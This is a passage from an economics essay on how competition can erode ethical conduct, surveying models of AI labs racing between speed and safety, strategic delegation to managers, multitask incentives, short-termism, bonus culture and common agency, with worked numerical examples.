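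| | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the hazard externality is removed first. The order matters because the two forces multiply: a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, that average falls to 44 percent, and the hazard externality accounts for most of the gap.

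Either the force Dafoe describes or the one his critic describes could matter more, depending on how dangerous the technology is. These percentages illustrate a scenario and do not measure the real industry. Gan took the speed and danger of the race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Since discounting and the hazard externality explain little of that speed, the contest had to account for the rest.

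### When competition lowers incomes

In the contest, a steeper slope means an actor gives up more to keep a value. Competition can also lower an actor's income until it can no longer afford to keep a value, even if the cost has not changed. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) makes this argument, treating ethical conduct as a normal good, which people buy more of as their income rises.

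Suppose, using invented figures, that the owner of a shoe factory would give up as much as a fifth of his income to avoid employing children. He earns $100,000 a year, and employing only adults costs him $15,000 in forgone income, so he employs only adults. Then his competitors hire children and cut their prices. He has to match those prices, and his income falls to $50,000. He would still give up a fifth of it, but that is now $10,000, less than the $15,000 it costs to employ only adults, so he hires children too. Shleifer argues that people who blame greed for such conduct often overlook competition.

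Child labour can also spread among families. If parents who send their children to work gain an advantage over their neighbours in the competition for food or status, the neighbours have a reason to do the same. Corruption spreads in markets when it lowers a firm's costs, for instance when an official takes a bribe to reduce a tariff. A firm that pays the bribe can undercut one that pays the full tariff. But a bribe charged on top of the official fee raises the firm's costs, so the firm has a reason to complain to the police.

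Competition for investors' money can also make it more expensive for companies to resist manipulating their reported earnings. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, a company with a high share price could raise money cheaply, attract staff with stock options and buy other companies with its shares. Shleifer notes that many young firms, including Amazon, paid for their operations by issuing shares, and that some firms might not have survived without creative accounting. Mature companies with low share prices risked being taken over by rivals with higher ones. A chief executive in that position would have given up much more by reporting honestly than one whose competitors were also honest.

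On this account, moral appeals work better where competition is weak. Nike can afford to respond to protests about child labour because its brand earns it more than it needs to stay in business, while a subcontractor that barely covers its costs can't. Shleifer also doubts that markets will correct the problem by themselves, because in the short run most buyers want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them.

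Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to improve ethical behaviour in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both privately and through government enforcement. In the factory example, the owner would go back to employing adults once his income passed $75,000. Shleifer also argues that ideas of what is ethical become less tribal as societies grow richer. That would be a change in values, and would need different evidence. The paper supports these claims with examples rather than measurements, so it shows how the mechanism could work but not how strong it is.

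### Why competition may make no difference

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) finds, by contrast, that under certain conditions the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically suppliers behave. The paper focuses mainly on cases where customers prefer the less ethical supplier, such as a doctor who prescribes opioids too freely or a company that hides its product's flaws. Suppliers in these markets often say that if they refused, someone else would do it.

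In the model, each supplier chooses a price *p* and an ethical level *a*. Customers who dislike the supplier's scruples react as if the price had gone up by φ(*a*), so they respond to a net price *P* = *p* + φ(*a*). Demand *D* depends only on the net prices of all the suppliers. Each unit costs *c* to produce and brings society a benefit *W*(*a*), and α is the weight the supplier gives to this benefit relative to profit. If the supplier counts only the effects of its own sales, its utility is

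[*p* − *c* + α*W*(*a*)] · *D*(*P*).

Replacing *p* with *P* − φ(*a*) gives

[*P* − *c* + α*W*(*a*) − φ(*a*)] · *D*(*P*).

If the net price is held fixed, a supplier that becomes more ethical cuts its price by just enough to keep its customers as satisfied as before, so demand stays the same. Only α*W*(*a*) − φ(*a*) changes. The supplier therefore picks the ethical level that maximises this difference, where α*W*′(*a*) = φ′(*a*). Neither demand nor its elasticity (how sharply sales fall when the price rises) appears in this condition, so competition affects the net price the supplier then sets, but not its ethics.

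This is because two effects of competition cancel out. Fiercer competition makes an ethical supplier lose more customers, but it also lowers prices, so each lost customer is worth less. In an invented example, a supplier with 100 customers considers an ethical step that the customers dislike as much as a $1 price increase. Those who leave go to an equally ethical rival, so their departure does no moral harm.

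| | Customers lost | Profit on each | Total profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild competition | 5 | $20 | $100 |
| Fierce competition, flexible price | 20 | $5 | $100 |
| Fierce competition, fixed price | 20 | $20 | $400 |

The first two rows show the profit margins a supplier would choose if it were free to set its price. If the supplier values the ethical step at $1.50 per customer, or $150 in total, it takes the step in both rows.

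This does not refute Shleifer, because the two models make different assumptions about what money is worth to the supplier. Dewatripont and Tirole add profit to the weighted social benefit, so a dollar matters as much to a supplier who is nearly bankrupt as to a rich one, and falling income cannot reduce anyone's willingness to pay for ethics. That assumption seems reasonable for a large company whose shareholders have most of their wealth elsewhere, while Shleifer's suits an owner who lives on the profits of one factory.

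The result holds whether suppliers compete by setting prices or quantities, and even if they collude tacitly. It also holds if a supplier cares about the whole industry's emissions and not just its own. But it requires suppliers to care about consequences in proportion to how much they sell. If suppliers instead consider an act wrong in itself, however many customers it affects, their moral objection stays the same as the profit at stake changes. These suppliers behave less ethically when competition makes each firm larger, because more profit is at stake, and can behave more ethically when new firms enter and each becomes smaller.

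The cost of behaving ethically must also rise in proportion to output, and prices must be free to move. Dewatripont and Tirole focus mostly on cases where prices cannot move. Some governments fix the prices of taxi rides and doctors' visits, and platforms can limit what apps charge. In the last row of the table, a fixed price keeps the margin at $20 while competition raises the number of lost customers to 20. The ethical step now costs the supplier $400, so the supplier no longer takes it. The effect reverses when customers are ethical, because a supplier that cannot cut its price can attract them only by behaving better.

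Limited liability can have the same effect as a price regulation. An unusually ethical supplier would like to offer a discount to customers who dislike its scruples, but it can't keep selling below cost, so it has no room for the discount once competition has pushed prices close to cost. In the model, as competition becomes extremely intense, every supplier ends up at the ethical level that the least ethical profit-making firm would choose, because the others care as much as before but can't afford to act on it.

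Non-profits reach this limit even sooner because their revenue only has to cover their costs, so they have no profit margin to give up. They behave at least as ethically as their for-profit rivals, but intense competition pushes them towards the same low standards, which is why Dewatripont and Tirole consider protecting them. So the usual complaint about markets is partly right, but for a narrower reason than its supporters tend to give.

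### When misconduct carries penalties

Dewatripont and Tirole leave out the risk of getting caught. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, includes it and finds that competition can increase or reduce misconduct. Real scandals show no simple link between misconduct and the number of competitors. More than 6,000 firms were active in the British market for payment protection insurance when misselling was widespread, while between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, an interest rate at the centre of another scandal.

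In the model, misconduct increases profit, troubles the conscience of the manager who commits it, and raises the chance of a penalty. If new firms enter the market and halve each existing firm's sales without affecting prices, the extra profit from misconduct halves, and so does the harm to the manager's conscience. The expected penalty also halves, because its size depends on the firm's profits. Since all three halve, the level of misconduct stays the same.

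But if the new competition also halves the profit margin, the penalty falls to a quarter of what it was, and misconduct increases. This happens in mass markets, where firms respond to new rivals by cutting prices. In niche markets, firms may instead raise prices for their most loyal customers. Their margins then grow, so they have more to lose from getting caught, and misconduct declines. Low margins weaken the deterrent to misconduct here, whereas they help to preserve ethics in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

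Thanassoulis separates these cases from misconduct that provokes an immediate emotional reaction, such as, he suggests, money laundering. The discomfort this second kind causes is roughly the same however many customers are involved. A small firm in a crowded market earns too little from the misconduct to outweigh the discomfort, so crowded markets stay clean. With a handful of larger firms, a clean market and widespread misconduct are both possible equilibria. This agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole's result for people who consider an act wrong in itself, since in both models smaller firms have less to gain by overcoming their scruples. But Thanassoulis says it is still an open question which kinds of financial misconduct provoke an immediate emotional reaction.

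### Does a winner-take-all race fit?

A race for one large prize lacks the falling margin that makes competition harmless in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. In the contest between A and B, the prize stayed at 20 as the contest became more decisive. If it had fallen from 20 to 10 as *r* rose from 0.5 to 1, each rival would have kept investing 0.25, and competition would have been irrelevant there too. Companies racing to build the first system of a new kind have no obvious reason to expect the prize to shrink just because their rivals have caught up, so their position is closer to that of the supplier with a fixed price.

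Many AI products are also free. *Incentives and Ethics* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, treats the "zero lower bound" on prices in the technology industry as a form of fixed price. A company that already gives its chatbot away cannot cut its price to make up for extra caution, and users annoyed by cautious answers may switch to a rival.

A safety test can cost the same however many customers a company has. A $10 million test adds $1 per customer for a company with ten million customers, and $2 for one with five million. If competition divides the market among more companies, each finds the same test harder to justify. The harm from a catastrophe may not be proportional to sales either, since a dangerous model could cause one before many people used it.

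Other decisions at the same company may fit the model better. Suppose it charges a monthly fee and chooses how much of each subscriber's data to keep. The harm from keeping data and the revenue lost by not keeping it both grow with the number of subscribers, and the fee can change. In that case, fiercer competition for subscribers need not reduce privacy, despite Dafoe's concern. The model doesn't support a general conclusion about the AI industry, because a company can face a fixed prize in one decision and a flexible price in another.

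### Models of the AI race

In 2026 several economists published models of the AI race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the probability of disaster but delays arrival. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in coming first and that unsafe AI could be catastrophic for everyone, according to an account from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026).

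When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, which makes development faster and disaster more likely. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained, "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

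This would explain how the head of an AI company could sincerely warn about the technology while building it as fast as possible. By the regret criterion, there may be nothing wrong with the company's objective. But the model assumes stable preferences, so it shows only that such behaviour is consistent with stable preferences.

The explanation also assumes that the danger is much the same whether or not the firm takes part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision because it weighs equally on racing and on holding back. In Gan's model it still affects the decision, because a lab's own speed adds to the hazard and the lab counts a third of the hazard it adds. The more a company's own conduct affects the total danger, the weaker its excuse that others would cause the catastrophe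 anyway.

Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them. Two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50 percent, and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. In this calculation, the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. With three labs, making the contest half as decisive cuts capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power.

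The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main scenario they do, but not by much. When one of three labs cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three followed the rule. With a smaller prize, rivals may even speed up when one lab slows down slightly.

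*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release a product rather than how fast they develop it. Two firms can each deploy an AI system now or wait one period and test it privately. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes damage that the firm only partly pays for. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. If a system proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it and the harm stops.

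In the simplest case, private testing detects every unsafe system, so firms learn nothing from releasing early that they could not learn by waiting. In the following illustration of that case, each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and the chance that both are safe is 72 percent. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one. Early release on its own therefore has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The table gives firm A's total payoff over the two periods for two values of the first mover's later market share.

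| | First mover keeps 80% | First mover keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Only A deploys early | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Only B deploys early | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Both deploy early | 0.39 | 0.39 |

When the first mover keeps 80 percent, deploying early is better for A whatever B does. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both firms deploy early and get 0.39 each instead of the 0.44 they would get if both waited. When the first mover keeps 60 percent, A prefers to wait if B waits and to deploy if B deploys. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome in this second case, where both deploy, a race driven by the fear of missing out. Talking might be enough to prevent it, as with a safety standard that is useless to a company adopting it alone, but would not be enough in the 80 percent case.

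The firms' technical similarity makes the race worse in this case. If both build on much the same technology, their systems are more likely to both be safe. A firm that waits is then more likely to face an established competitor, which makes entering first more valuable.

Competition can also cause too little early deployment. When private tests are unreliable and the two systems have similar flaws, each firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. Both may then wait for the other to go first, even though their joint profit would be highest if both released at once. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, a low risk of an unsafe system leads to a race, a higher risk leads to too little early release, and a very high risk leads to no early release whether or not the firms compete.

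"Too little" here is judged by the firms' joint profit. Society may be better off if neither releases early, since the firms do not bear all the harm. The result also depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does lasting damage, which they could not do in the catastrophes in the other models. Still, it makes a delayed release harder to interpret, because the company may care more about safety than its rival does, or it may be waiting for the rival to take the first risk.

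## Objectives set by owners, employers and governments

A firm's owner can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager whose goal is something other than profit. To explain why, Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, uses the example of a monopolist, firm B, and a possible newcomer, firm A. A profits from entering the market only if B does not fight back. Once A has entered, B earns more by sharing the market than by fighting. If B cares only about profit, it will not fight, so A enters. But if B's owner has already appointed a manager known to care more about market share than profit, A expects a fight and stays out, and B keeps its monopoly.

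Economists use the term strategic delegation for cases where a principal gives its agent an objective different from its own to change how rivals behave. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, trace the idea to Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents". One of his examples was using sadists to collect extortion money. Their victims expect them to carry out threats that a calculating boss would find pointless.

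### A bonus for every unit sold

Vickers, Fershtman and Judd (1987, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*) and Sklivas (1987, *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*) applied the idea to everyday competition between a few firms. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total number sold. If A sells *q*₁ and B sells *q*₂, A's profit is *q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). The owners first announce how they will pay their managers. The managers see both contracts and then choose quantities at the same time.

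Each owner may reward its manager for profit plus θ per unit sold. A's manager then maximises

*q*₁(12 + θ₁ − *q*₁ − *q*₂),

and the best response to B's quantity is (12 + θ₁ − *q*₂)/2. For every extra unit that one manager sells, the other sells half a unit less. Solving the two best responses together gives

*q*₁ = (12 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)/3.

So when A's owner raises the bonus by 1, A's sales go up by two thirds of a unit and B's go down by one third. The bonus need not raise the manager's total pay, because the owner can lower the fixed salary to match. The owner therefore wants the θ₁ that maximises A's profit, which is now

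(12 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)(12 − θ₁ − θ₂)/9.

This is highest when θ₁ = 3 − θ₂/4. If B pays no bonus, A's owner sets θ₁ at 3. If both owners reason this way, each sets a bonus of 2.4.

| | A sells | B sells | Price above cost | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only A pays a bonus (θ = 3) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both pay a bonus (θ = 2.4) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

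A earns more in the second row entirely because B sells less. If B had kept selling 4 units, A would have earned only 12 by selling 6.

The form of the contract matters little here. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and revenue instead of profit and quantity. Rtischev (2012) shows in *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit* that both contracts lead to the same quantities and profits, as does a commitment to overestimate demand. An owner might therefore get the same result by hiring an optimistic manager. Nobody at the firm would then feel a conflict between their values and their work, although the firm would still be pursuing something other than its owner's goal.

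### A distorted manager and a trapped owner

Both explanations of a race to the bottom apply to this example, one to the managers and the other to the owners. Competition gives the managers a different objective from their owners'. If a unit costs 6 to make, a bonus of 2.4 per unit leads a manager to act as if it cost 3.6, which is a pressure weight of 0.4 on the cost of production. The owners face a collective-action problem. Each knows what it wants and chooses correctly given what the other does, but both would earn 16 instead of 11.52 if neither paid a bonus.

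The regret criterion gives different answers for the manager and the owner. If B's sales stayed at 4.8 units, A's manager could raise A's profit by 1.44, to 12.96, by selling 3.6 units, so the manager is making a mistake by the owner's standard. But A's owner can't correct it by dropping the bonus, because B's manager would see the change and sell 5.6 units, and A's profit would fall to 10.24. An observer who removed the bonus at one firm would see its manager sell less, and might wrongly conclude that the owner had designed a bad contract.

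The owners would have to make any pact to solve this problem, and their customers would have good reason to oppose it. When both firms pay bonuses, total sales rise from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls by 1.6. Customers gain 14.08 (measured by the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay), while the two firms together lose 8.96. Fershtman and Judd also find that production shifts towards the firm with lower costs, which further increases efficiency.

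Bonuses can also raise one owner's profit. If B's unit cost is 3 higher than A's, bonuses increase A's profit from 25 to 25.92 and cut B's from 4 to 0.72. A would therefore refuse a pact to abolish them, even though both owners care only about profit.

Governments can also change firms' incentives, as owners do. Fershtman and Judd compare their managers to exporters in earlier work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, where a government changes its own firms' incentives so that foreign rivals produce less. If A and B are in different countries and sell everything in a third, a subsidy of 3 per unit has the same effect as a bonus of 3. If only A's government pays it, A's country earns 18 after deducting the subsidy. When both governments pay subsidies, each country earns 11.52, and buyers in the third country benefit.

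The incentive to distort is strongest when a firm has a few rivals. A monopolist has nobody to influence, and a firm with many competitors is too small to influence them. In this example the equilibrium bonus is 2.4 with two or three firms, about 1.07 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. Adding competitors therefore eventually reduces this kind of distortion, whereas in Gan's model of the AI race adding labs makes each one race harder.

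### When rivals follow instead of retreating

The sales bonus works because B sells less when it expects A to sell more. If the firms instead set prices for slightly different products, B responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so an aggressive manager leaves A worse off. Fershtman and Judd show that owners then want managers who are less aggressive than a profit-maximiser.

Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* its rival's, both measured above cost. Managers who maximise profit each charge 4 and earn 32. If owners can adjust the incentive, in equilibrium they deduct about 0.55 per unit sold from the profit their managers maximise. Both managers then charge about 4.36, and each firm earns about 33.3. The owners again gain from distorting their managers' objectives, but this time customers pay higher prices. Sklivas also finds that quantity-setting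 firms end up closer to perfect competition and price-setting firms closer to collusion.

The difference also depends on which contracts owners can write. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) models owners who can reward or penalise managers for the rival's profit. Owners make managers more aggressive against a rival who sets quantities and less aggressive against one who sets prices, by just enough that the final prices and quantities are the same in both cases.

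Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove a much more general result in *What to maximize if you must*. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of the distortion benefits the player if rivals can observe it. A very small distortion has almost no direct effect on the player's payoff, because it moves the player only slightly away from its best choice. But the reaction it provokes from rivals usually has a larger effect. Which direction of distortion helps is not specified by the theorem and depends on whether rivals retreat or follow.

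### Whether rivals can see the contract

Suppose A's owner announces a bonus of 3, B's manager believes it, and B cuts its sales to 3. A's best choice is then to sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25, instead of selling 6 and earning 18. So A's owner would like to cancel the bonus secretly once B has cut its sales. If B's manager expects this, the announcement has no effect.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that an unobservable contract cannot serve as a commitment when everyone knows that some contract would fully solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent. Usually no contract can fully solve them, and the terms an owner uses to motivate a manager or share risk may then commit the firm as a side effect. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study public contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret. Announcing these contracts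 can still have some effect, depending on how the agents' actions interact and how directly the other side's actions affect each principal.

*Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) briefly reviews models in which rivals see a manager's contract only imperfectly. In some, a little noise destroys the value of commitment, while others restore it if rivals have some chance of seeing the contract accurately. The paper's own model assumes that everything is visible but has managers choose quantities in turn. With two firms and the numbers above, the second firm's owner pays a bonus of 4 and earns 12, while the first firm pays no bonus and earns 8. Without bonuses, the first firm would have earned 18 and the second 9.

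From 2006, American law required public companies to explain in detail how they paid their top executives. This made it possible to test whether firms set pay differently when rivals can see it. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, examined industries where rivals tend to retreat from an aggressive competitor. About 15 percent of firms in these industries had tied the chief executive's pay to revenue before the rule, and about 10 percent did so for the first time in their first year under it. More than 15 percent of firms with above-median market shares made the change, compared with less than 7 percent of the others. Firms in industries where rivals tend to follow each other showed no similar pattern.

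Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, also found that a firm's production costs rose by about 5 percent when it adopted revenue-based pay. Once the contracts were public, firms spent less on production if their rivals relied more on such pay, but he found no such response before the disclosure rule. Margins fell as these pay practices spread, which fits the last row of the table of bonuses. The shift to revenue-based pay followed disclosure and was concentrated in large firms, which is not easily explained by the ordinary uses of such pay, such as protecting an executive from changes in costs that nobody at the firm controls. The evidence is weaker where it depends on sorting industries by how rivals react, which Bloomfield says is notoriously difficult.

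Laboratory evidence is less favourable to the theory. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) reports an experiment in which owners could choose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a sales bonus. Owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because the people playing the managers did not respond to the contracts as the theory predicts. The bonus raises the owner's profit only if the rival's manager responds by competing less aggressively, which a manager who resents the pressure may not do.

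The contracts themselves can also resolve the owners' dilemma. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017), in *The Bargaining–sales‐delegation Game*, find that when managers bargain with owners over their contracts, owners may end up paying no sales bonuses and escape the dilemma. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showing that people who act through delegates can sometimes cooperate even in a game played only once.

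### Owners who care about safety

So far the owners have wanted only profit. Now suppose each unit sold also does harm that both owners count as a loss of 3, whichever firm sells it, so an owner's utility is its profit minus 3*Q*. Each owner can hire a manager who shares this concern or one who ignores the harm completely (λ = 1). The table gives the owners' utilities, with A's first.

| | B's manager shares the concern | B's manager ignores harm |
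|---|---|---|
| A's manager shares the concern | 0, 0 | −11, 4 |
| A's manager ignores harm | 4, −11 | −8, −8 |

If two competing owners both hire managers who care about harm, each manager sells 3 units. If only one manager ignores harm, that manager sells 5 units and the rival cuts sales to 2. Each owner does better by hiring a manager who ignores harm, whatever the other owner does, so both do. Total sales then rise from 6 units to 8, and both owners are worse off by their own values, which have not changed.

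Caring more about harm doesn't protect an owner from this trap. If each owner minded only the harm from its own firm's sales, it would choose a manager with a pressure weight of 0.6. Owners who mind all the harm choose the full weight of 1, because each unit the rival doesn't sell both leaves a higher price for their own firm and prevents harm.

An owner who values safety has a strategic reason to hire a less careful manager if the rival's activity hurts the owner, the rival will see whom the owner has hired, and the rival will do less as a result. If the rival can't see the choice, the owner does best with a manager who shares its values. If the rival would speed up in response to a faster competitor, the owner does better with a manager who is more careful than the owner. A visibly cautious chief executive might therefore suit a lab in Gan's main scenario, where rivals slow down when one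 lab does.

Voters face a similar choice when they elect the people who will negotiate for them. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, find that voters can gain by supporting candidates who care less about the environment than the voters themselves do. A negotiator who cares less about pollution is harder to persuade to reduce it, so the other country bears more of the burden. When pollution is fully global, the elected politicians ignore the environment and their agreement achieves nothing. If governments can't negotiate, the elected politicians can be greener.

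Cooperation between countries can lead them to appoint agents whose objectives differ from their own. *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* models two countries that decide whether to merge their markets for emission permits, then each appoint an agent to decide how many permits to issue. Each country appoints someone who shares its views if the markets stay separate, but someone who cares less about the damage from emissions if they merge, which can make the merger not worthwhile.

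### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Employers offer most bonuses for reasons unrelated to manipulating rivals. An employer may want more of something it can count, but the bonus may lead workers to neglect things it can't count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides attention between several tasks. They mention a South Carolina teacher whose school caught her in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating.

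Much of their analysis assumes that the agent cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided. Suppose an engineer is willing to work 35 hours a week for a flat salary. Her employer asks her to spend 25 hours writing new features and 10 testing them, and she has no reason to refuse. Then the employer introduces a bonus for features, which it can count, but cannot reward testing. Every hour of testing now costs her some of the bonus, so she works 45 hours and spends them all on features.

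Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat salary can be the best contract even when the employer could measure part of the work perfectly. They also treat job design as a way to control incentives. For example, the employer could pay one engineer a bonus and give testing to a second engineer on a flat salary.

Competition can change which contract the employer prefers. Suppose the ten hours of testing are worth $3,000 a week to the firm and the bonus scheme costs it $500.

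| Value of an hour on features | Flat salary | Bonus for features |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,500 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $8,000 | $8,500 |

If a race with a rival doubles the value of new features, the employer switches to the bonus, and the engineer's testing falls from ten hours to none. The employer values testing as much as before, but the engineer's operative objective has changed completely. If she believes that testing matters, that objective is now distorted, because the race made new features more valuable to her employer.

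### Pressure from the stock market

Shareholders can shift managers' attention from the long term to the short term, because this year's earnings are easier to see than the firm's future. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows that this can happen even if investors are never fooled.

In Stein's model, a manager can increase this year's earnings at the expense of later ones, and investors use this year's earnings to predict the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that postponing *b* million dollars of maintenance raises earnings by *b* now but costs the firm *b* + *b*²/20 later, and that each million of unexpected earnings adds $3 million to the firm's market value. If the manager weights the current share price at one quarter and the firm's real value at three quarters, he or she will postpone $10 million of maintenance. This costs the firm $15 million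 later, a net loss of $5 million.

Investors know that managers inflate earnings, so they subtract $10 million from the reported figure before valuing the firm. The manager gains nothing from the deception but can't stop, because investors would subtract the $10 million from honest earnings too and cut the firm's market value by $30 million. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between managers and the market. Everybody would be better off if managers reported honestly and investors trusted them, but every manager would then have a reason to start inflating earnings.

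The amount postponed depends on how much weight the manager gives the current share price. A manager who gave it no weight would postpone nothing, and one who gave it half would postpone $30 million. The weight may be higher when a firm needs to sell shares soon or its managers fear a takeover, so competition for capital can increase the distortion even if no contract changes.

Managers admit to such behaviour in surveys. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Fifty-five percent would delay a new project even at a small cost in value, and 78 percent would give up some value for smoother earnings. These answers are about what executives would do,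 so we can't tell from them how much value firms actually lose. They are still striking because the executives had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were. Many also seem to know they are giving up long-term value, which fits a distorted objective better than ignorance of the consequences.

### Competition for talent

Employers also compete for staff, which can push bonuses above the level any of them would choose alone. *Bonus Culture* (2016), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, analyses this competition when some tasks are not measured and talent is hard to recognise.

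Suppose a talented trader produces 10 units of measurable profit and an ordinary one produces 5, but an employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Ordinary traders can earn 50 elsewhere. With little competition for talent, an employer can attract talented traders by offering them a total of 60, which it could pay as a salary of 40 and a bonus of 2 per unit. An ordinary trader would earn only 50 under this contract, so they would gain nothing by pretending to be talented.

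Suppose an employer offers traders a salary of 40 plus a bonus of 2 per unit, so that talented traders, who produce 10 units, earn 60 and ordinary traders, who produce 5, earn 50. If rivals bid the pay of talented traders up to 100, the employer can't just add 40 to the salary, because ordinary traders would then earn 90 and all apply. To keep them away, the employer has to cut the salary to nothing and pay a bonus of 10 per unit. The bonus is now five times as large, although the increase wasn't meant to make anyone work harder. It also leads traders to give less attention to anything the employer doesn't measure, such as managing risk or helping colleagues.

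Bénabou and Tirole find that some competition for staff is useful, because an employer with too much power over its workers makes incentives too weak in order to pay them less. As competition increases, total welfare first rises and then falls, and the loss under perfect competition can be much larger than under a single employer. Bonuses then distort the staff's objectives, but a firm that cut its bonuses alone would lose its best people, so employers face a collective-action problem. A cap on bonuses can help, but it may cause other distortions.

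### Several principals and one agent

A company often answers to several principals at once, which economists call common agency. Its investors want a return, and a government may buy its products, license them or both. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2023) traces the theory to work by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston in 1985 and 1986, and lists lobbying, health care and finance among its uses.

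In the simplest version, each principal offers the agent a payment for each thing it might do. Suppose a company can launch a product now or test it for another year. Investors would pay up to 10 for an immediate launch, and the company's staff value the extra testing at 3. If the investors are the only principal, the company launches. Now suppose a government that buys the product offers up to 8 for the extra testing. Testing is then worth 11 in total and launching 10, so the company tests. Neither the government's money nor the staff's values would have been enough alone. A second principal can therefore let a company act on values that the first principal's payment had outweighed. It can also add to the investors' pressure, as a military customer in a hurry would.

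Bernheim and Whinston showed in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986) that offers of this kind have equilibria in which the agent chooses the action with the greatest total value to itself and the principals. That total leaves out the interests of anyone who makes no offer, such as a bystander whom the product might injure. Their *Common Agency* (1986) shows that when the principals can't observe the agent's action, the outcome is efficient only if they could have obtained it by working together, for no more than they would pay if they could observe the action. This is often impossible when the agent dislikes risk.

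Customers who pay more for each improvement in safety give a company a reason to keep improving. But if a licence requires only a minimum level of safety, the regulator gives the company a strong reason to reach that level and no reason to exceed it, so any safety beyond the minimum depends on what investors want.

Principals can also block each other. Han and Xiong give an example with two principals and an agent who sides with the first. The first principal could be investors who choose whether to fund safety testing, the second a government that chooses whether to buy, and the agent a company. The table gives the investors' payoff first and the government's second.

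| | Government buys | Government doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Investors fund testing | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Investors don't fund testing | 8, −8 | 0, 0 |

If the government's contract lets the company decide whether the sale goes ahead, the investors will withdraw the funding and the company will complete the sale. The government expects this and doesn't offer to buy, so the government and the investors each get 0 when they could have had 1. Han and Xiong show that the better outcome is possible if both announce their contracts publicly and the government keeps the final decision on the sale. The government can then refuse to buy unless the investors have committed to testing.

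## Selection and changes in what people value

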